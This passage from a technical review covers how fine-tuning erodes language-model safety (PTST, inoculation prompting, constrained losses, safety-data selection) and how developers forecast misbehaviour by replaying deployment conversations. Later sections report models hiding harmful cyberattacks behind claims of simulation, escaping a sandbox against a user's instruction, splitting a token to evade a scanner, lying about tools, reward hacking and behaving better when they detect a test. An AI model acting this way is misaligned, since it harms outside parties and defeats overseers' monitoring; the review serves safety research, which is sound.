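PTST did not fully restore the original safety in any of these cases, but it came close in most. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it lowered accuracy by less than a point. After tuning on OpenOrca, the PTST model answered more school science questions correctly (66.0% compared with 53.0%), though this came from a single run. Stopping ordinary training early gave a worse balance between safety and accuracy than PTST did.

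Lyu and colleagues say they have little understanding of why this works, but suggest that the model can combine a skill learned under one template with the safety rules in another. The results in the first table suggest a more specific reason. After tuning with the safety prompt, the model was less safe with that prompt (18.1%) than with the plain template (6.8%). During tuning, the prompt had come before thousands of direct answers and no refusals, so it may have become a cue to answer. Leaving the prompt out of tuning would preserve its earlier association with refusing. This would also explain why tuning with one safety prompt and deploying with a different one still made the model noticeably less safe.

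PTST protects a model only while the operator controls the template, because the model is less safe when a user removes the safety prompt. PTST is also weaker against optimised attacks. GCG succeeded 15% of the time against the model tuned on GSM8K with PTST, compared with 2% against the original model with the same safety prompt.

PTST did less well in the main later test, which applied it to a different problem. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tuned models on data that demonstrated bad behaviour, then added a corrective instruction when using them. In one experiment the data taught sycophancy (agreeing with users' wrong answers), and the best of seven corrective instructions reduced it only slightly. This was not an exact replication, because they put the instruction in the user's message rather than the system prompt. PTST seems better at preserving a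 model's existing refusals than at suppressing bad behaviour that tuning has just taught it.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting creates the opposite mismatch. If a response $y$ in the tuning data shows unwanted behaviour, the developer adds an instruction $i$ asking for that behaviour, and removes it in use:

$$\text{training: } -\log p_\theta(y \mid i, x), \qquad \text{use: } y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

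Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in capitalised Spanish. Ordinary tuning taught the model to use both Spanish and capitals. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the tuned model later answered in English but still often wrote in capitals.

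They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. A training prompt describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour for all three datasets. The models still learned the narrow fault, probably because the prompt described general malice rather than insecure code.

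Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the bad response more probable, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model's behaviour everywhere. For example, if an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 90%, the learning signal from that word falls from about 0.99 to 0.10.

A further experiment supports this account. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction at inoculating the model against Spanish. A similar prompt about Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect, so a learned association isn't always enough.

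Wichers and colleagues tested the method on reward hacking, training only on programming solutions that passed the visible test but failed others. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, Qwen-2-7B still wrote more correct solutions after tuning than before. All four prompts beat PTST. Adding inoculation prompts to clean data caused no significant loss of task performance, which matters because a developer may not know which examples are faulty.

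A developer can choose a prompt by measuring, before tuning, how strongly each candidate produces the bad behaviour. This measure correlated with the prompt's later success in four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. It failed for the Qwen base model, which did not follow the instructions. Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy much more than telling it to "respond" that way.

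Some of the benefit of inoculation prompting may come from the mismatch between training and test prompts. Drawing on seven experimental setups, Riché and Warncke (2026) warn in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that researchers can mistake the effect of a changed prompt for inoculation. According to a summary of the paper, even an arbitrary fixed prompt in training can confine what the model learns to contexts with that prompt. Wanted behaviour may then also weaken when the prompt is absent, though rewording the prompt across examples reduces the problem. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much less well than relevant ones.

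More seriously for safety, the behaviour can come back. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026), inoculation cut misaligned answers from 11% to 2% when the model had no system prompt, but some system prompts raised the rate to 13%, slightly above the rate without inoculation. In a related experiment, even a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless increased misalignment. A safety test with only the default prompt would have missed this.

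*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives developers a way to look for prompts that bring back bad behaviour after inoculation prompting. The prompts that brought back the most bad behaviour produced activations close to those of the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicted re-elicitation better than comparing the text alone. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible repair that treats the inoculation prompt as a form of corruption. The repair puts the prompt back and trains the model to respond as it does without it.

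Variants of inoculation prompting have their own problems. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied the bad behaviour to an invented token, but related prompts without the token still increased misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted the belief, but this did not protect it from emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompts, by contrast, kept reward-hacking models about as well behaved as models that had never learned to hack.

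Inoculation also requires the developer to know about the bad behaviour in advance, and it may wear off in longer training. It made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to misbehave when asked. Suppressing a fault also does not always produce the right behaviour. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected users' false claims.

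### Limiting changes to the first tokens

Qi and colleagues changed the loss instead of the prompt. When they tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in just six updates, and predictions for the first few tokens of the response changed the most. Because refusals depend so heavily on those tokens, they designed a loss that restrains change at each position $t$:

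$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\big(\beta_t \log r_t\big)\right], \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before tuning, and $r_t$ measures how much more likely the tuned model has made the training token. The constant $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the restraint. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the loss multiplies each token's gradient by

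$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}}.$$

At the start $r_t = 1$ and $w_t = 1$, so training begins normally. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token becomes ten times as likely, its weight is about 0.02 if it is third in the response and 0.89 if it is thirtieth. The model therefore soon stops changing how it opens a response but continues to learn the rest.

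The table gives attack success after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on each dataset, and the task score where there is one. The task in Samsum is summarising conversations, and in SQL Create Context it is writing database queries.

| Tuning data | Attack success: ordinary loss | Constrained loss | Task score: ordinary loss | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
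| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

On Samsum, the constraint removed most of the safety loss but lowered the task score by 1.6 points. The trade-off was worse on GSM8K, where safety improved by 1.3 points but accuracy fell by 4.3, about a quarter of what the model had gained from tuning. The effect on task performance depends on the model, since Gemma-1.1-7B lost no accuracy on GSM8K under the constraint. Gemma also stayed almost as safe as before after ordinary tuning on the three harmless datasets, so it needed less protection there.

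The constraint works only if whoever runs the training chooses to use it. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can apply it, but it doesn't protect a model whose weights are public. Wang and colleagues also cite a later attack that gets past defences acting only on the first tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes constraining selected safety tokens instead.

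Deeper safety training beforehand may also help. Qi and colleagues found that a model they had trained on recovery examples lost less safety than the original when both were fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety training.

### Adding safety data and choosing it well

A simpler approach is to add harmful requests paired with safe responses to the task data. When Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 such examples to GSM8K, attack success rates on AdvBench and DirectHarm4 fell close to zero. Both benchmarks consist mostly of short, direct requests, like the added examples.

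The safety data helped less with a new set of 100 prompts that began like mathematics problems and ended with a harmful request. With the safety prompt in both training and use, attack success on this set was 38% without the safety data and 12% with it. With PTST, the rates were 5% without the data and 4% with it. The test was narrow because all 100 prompts ended with versions of the same request, but it shows that a model trained with safety data can remain vulnerable to harmful requests that resemble the fine-tuning task.

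Adding safety examples at random is also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues drew them from three public datasets and found large gains for some combinations of model and task, little benefit for others, and occasionally a loss of safety. They then separated harmful prompts the model already refused from those it answered unsafely, and used the same refusal as the training target for every prompt. Training on the prompts the model had answered unsafely produced the safer models in every case.

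Their method, DataRx, turns this into a ranking. It averages the model's activations over examples of refusal and over examples of compliance, giving the centres $C_r$ and $C_c$ at each layer. For an example $d$ with activation $h(d)$, the refusal score is

$$s(d) = \cos\big(h(d), C_r\big) - \cos\big(h(d), C_c\big),$$

averaged over the layers. DataRx computes this score for the dataset's safe response and for the model's own response to the same prompt, and selects the examples with the largest gap. With safety examples amounting to 1% of the data, Llama3-8B-Instruct's average attack success across the seven tasks was 13.7%, compared with 59.2% when the examples were random. A developer without access to activations could still run the model on a safety dataset and keep the prompts it fails.

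The original safety data can also affect how long the protection lasts. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* describes an experiment in which Llama-2 base models received chat training with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, chosen to be either similar or dissimilar to the data of a later task. After fine-tuning on that task, attack success was up to 10.33% higher in the models trained on the similar safety examples. The proposed explanation is that safety learned from a narrow range of data is easier to overwrite when later training covers the same range.

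This addresses a different risk from the advice to make safety data resemble the prompts in use, although the two seem to conflict. That advice is about covering harmful requests, while the aim here is for safe behaviour to survive later training. The developer of a general model rarely knows what others will tune it for, so varied safety data are a more practical goal than data unlike any one task. Whoever does the later tuning knows the task and can add refusals in its format, where results on the mathematics-style prompts suggest gaps will remain.

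### When an incoherent answer looks unsafe

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to respond meaningfully to harmful requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions whose answers are single letters. Some of the tuned versions then answered harmful requests with single characters too. Llama Guard, the classifier that judged the responses, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

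The version with the best accuracy on ARC had a measured harmful response rate of 48.7%, compared with 27.0% before tuning. A developer could easily mistake this for a large loss of safety. The same error can make a remedy look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA, which adjusts the parameter changes after tuning to preserve safety, reduced the rate to 5.8% with almost the same accuracy. But it also made the answers more coherent, so some of the apparent improvement may have occurred because the judge could classify them.

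Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of a tuned model's answers alongside its safety scores, because high perplexity can indicate incoherent text. Reading a sample of the answers would be a faster way to catch answers that are just single letters. If a model will only answer multiple-choice questions, they suggest using that format for the safety test too.

Even when a model's answers are coherent, safety results can conflict between test sets. After tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B became safer on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. The plain-template model that Lyu and colleagues tuned on GSM8K had an attack success rate of 0.3% on AdvBench and 11.0% on DirectHarm4. Results also vary by chance. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the same tuning run with different random seeds, the share of unsafe requests that Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled ranged from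 73% to 82%. If a remedy appears to improve safety by five points in a single run, the improvement may therefore be due to chance.

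## Testing on conversations that resemble deployment

When safety results conflict between test sets, a developer needs to know which set is closer to real use. The most direct check is to run the new model on contexts that users have already created. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described how OpenAI does this with conversations from the previous model (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They call the method deployment simulation.

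### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real service.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often the replies show it.
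5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations and compare the rates.

If $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the sampled openings, the forecast for misbehaviour $c$ is

$$\hat r_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_c(h_i, y_i), \qquad y_i \sim p_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid h_i),$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if the grader finds that misbehaviour in the reply $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. This estimates the deployment risk $R_{\text{use}}$ without importance weights, because the openings already occur in roughly the right proportions. Since the new model writes the whole reply, the estimate includes any mistakes that build up as it continues its own text. It doesn't cover prefills, because every reply starts from the first token.

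Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. They left out business customers, programming traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so the forecasts apply to a large part of ChatGPT use but not all of it.

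### How accurate the forecasts were

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts with those from a set of hard prompts, which were real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

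Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts gave no direction. Without extremism, the simulation still did better, scoring 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 for the hard prompts, but the sample is too small to say how much better it is.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

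| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over three releases and all 20 categories, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates.

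Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts formally, scoring each by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change, so the simulation is most useful as a warning of large changes.

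Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts without looking at the outcomes. The first forecasts did not significantly beat the hard prompts (p = 0.13). The revised ones did, but the evidence weakened to p = 0.047 after the researchers corrected an error that had made the hard prompts look worse.

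Replay can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 introduced calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues found this behaviour by running their automatic search on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so the method would have revealed it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common failure, and they ran the search after they knew about it.

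### Separating old conversations from an unrealistic test

A wrong forecast can have two causes. Users may be having different conversations by the time the new model is out, or the test environment may differ from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated them by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations after release. Let $r(A \to B)$ be the simulated rate when model $A$ continues model $B$'s conversations, and $r(A)$ the real rate for model $A$. Then

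$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{environment}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}}_{\text{conversation openings}}.$$

In the first ratio on the right, the model and the conversations match, so any difference beyond chance must come from the environment. In the second, only the openings change. The two errors can offset each other. If the environment makes a forecast too low by a factor of three and the old openings make it too high by a factor of two, the forecast ends up too low by a factor of only 1.5.

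The environment caused the largest errors and was the main reason calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the live service. They have since corrected this.

This result suggests that a developer should check the test environment before collecting newer conversations. But it comes from successive versions of one product, released a few months apart. A change in how conversations open could matter far more when a model gets new tools or a new kind of user.

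Newer conversations may still help. Within a single release, rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed system prompts during these periods, so the variation doesn't come only from users. The variation is still a reason to sample from the latest weeks rather than from the previous model's whole deployment.

Tools make a faithful environment much harder to build. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network. If the new model acts on live systems during the test, it can do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only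 access to network services.

To check realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked it which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean GPT-5.4 couldn't tell them apart. A human expert might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The original session also helps less when the new model acts very differently, which is when new failures seem most likely.

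### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't normally get a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error in the forecast rates rose from 1.75-fold with recent private conversations to 2.44-fold with WildChat. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

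A companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covers five OpenAI models and reports a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and real failure rates. The forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but too rough to show whether a failure's rate has doubled.

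The forecasts were worst for misbehaviour related to tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. By one measure, the forecast errors here were about 37 times larger than those for other categories. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which some of the graders relied on. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error for misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty got much worse.

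Public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This may be because ordinary chats reveal a general tendency that also matters when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common failures, such as following instructions too readily, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare and serious harm.

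### How many conversations a rare failure requires

The calculation behind the 0.57% bound for 520 benchmark prompts also gives the sample size for a rare failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability $p$ in each conversation, a developer needs $n$ conversations, where

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A failure that occurs 3 times per 100,000 conversations therefore takes about 100,000 conversations to detect reliably, and one that occurs once in 10 million takes about 30 million. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of producing the rarer failure even once.

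Measuring the rate takes far more data than finding one case. If the true rate is 3 per 100,000, a developer who tests 100,000 conversations could easily find one case or six. To reduce the typical error to 20% of the true rate, the developer needs about 25 cases, which requires about 830,000 conversations.

These figures assume a perfect grader. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it produces about 10 false alarms alongside the 3 real failures, so someone has to read the flagged replies.

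Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard for finding new kinds of misbehaviour in real GPT-5.4 conversations. They assumed that they would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, this gave a detection limit of 2.9 per 100,000, close to the limit for seeing a single case in about 100,000 conversations. They found no new kinds of misbehaviour above that rate.

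A developer can find rare failures more efficiently by sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting the estimated failure rate afterwards. If risky conversations make up 1% of use and 50% of the sample, each failure among them counts as 0.02 of a failure. This is importance weighting again, so it can't account for conversations missing from the logs.

### When the model recognises the test

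Evaluation awareness is a mismatch of its own, because a model suspects a test far more often in testing than in use. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, the two failure rates are

$$0.96 \times 1\% + 0.04 \times 5\% = 1.16\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.05 \times 1\% + 0.95 \times 5\% = 4.80\%.$$

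The model is about four times as likely to fail in use as in the test. Training on data similar to the test can also hide a problem, but evaluation awareness can hide one even if the developer has never trained on such data.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. To measure this on GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it thought it was in an alignment test or was considering how it would be graded or monitored.

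| Source of the conversation | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

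GPT-5.2 seemed to recognize most tests by obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. But the comparison used GPT-5.2's own earlier conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that an older model began. It might notice that the earlier replies aren't in its own style, a possibility the experiment didn't test.

Training can make a model's reasoning mention tests more often. OpenAI found in March 2026 that during part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. Later training had inconsistent effects. In a test where the model could falsify records, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become more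 honest or had learned not to write such reasoning down.

Newer models suspect far more often that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of cases in AISI's pre-release tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

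A model can suspect a test without behaving differently, so the 96% doesn't measure how wrong the results are. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

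To check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test, any developer can run its own tests with and without a clue that they are tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment of this kind, which used a task that tempts models to cheat. Telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This shows that a low failure rate can depend on the model recognising the test. However, the experiment covers only one task, and explicitly announcing a test may have a stronger effect than the subtler clues in ordinary evaluations.

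### When the model takes real systems for a simulation

The opposite mistake, treating a real system as part of a test, is more dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated.

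Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, but changed its view after rerunning the model from points in the transcript with edited evidence. When the edits added stronger signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed unless the evidence was unambiguous, and only then did it stop. Separate copies of the model, given individual tool results without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise them as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue, and had pursued its task recklessly.

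Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Adding clues that the attack was unauthorised made the model much less likely to go ahead. A more realistic test environment would not have corrected its error, because the model had already recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of them had given a model a task with no permitted solution along with mixed signs of whether the situation was simulated or real. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

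Those rates can't predict how often the models would misbehave in real use. The automated auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often users create similar situations. The models also correctly identified the test as a simulation, which may have made them more willing to act.

In a separate incident, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count misbehaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model describes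 the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

A model's reasoning can mislead automatic graders too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. The graders in OpenAI's deployment simulation also see the model's reasoning when grading the misalignment categories. A developer could run such graders with and without the reasoning, then examine the cases where the grades differ.

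### New uses, rare attacks and long tasks

Conversations with an older model show only what people asked of that model. If the new one can control a browser or work in a new profession, people will use it in contexts that the logs don't contain. A successful attack may also be too rare to appear in the sample, or may not exist until someone designs it for the new model. Developers still need to test directly with prefills, disguised requests and other attacks, even if these tests don't represent ordinary use.

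Replaying one reply at a time also misses failures that develop over many steps. In Williams and colleagues' early experiments on chat, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, but long tasks give a model many more chances to break a rule. If the chance is 0.1% at each step, and the steps are independent, the model breaks a rule at least once in about 1% of 10-step tasks and 63% of 1,000-step tasks.

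OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using a model that could work on its own for very long periods, it failed in several ways that existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one case, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the task's public instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the barrier around its working environment) so that it could post to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them, so a shorter test or a less persistent model would not have revealed the problem.

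In another case, a scanner detected an access token, a kind of password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. Each step could look acceptable on its own, and only the whole sequence showed that the model was evading the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of the environments where the model had misbehaved, with the safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

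These replays test long tool use better than replays of single replies do, but only for failures that OpenAI had already seen. The environments were imperfect reconstructions, and the model did not always attempt the same misbehaviour again. OpenAI restored only limited access, with continued monitoring, and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first several weeks.
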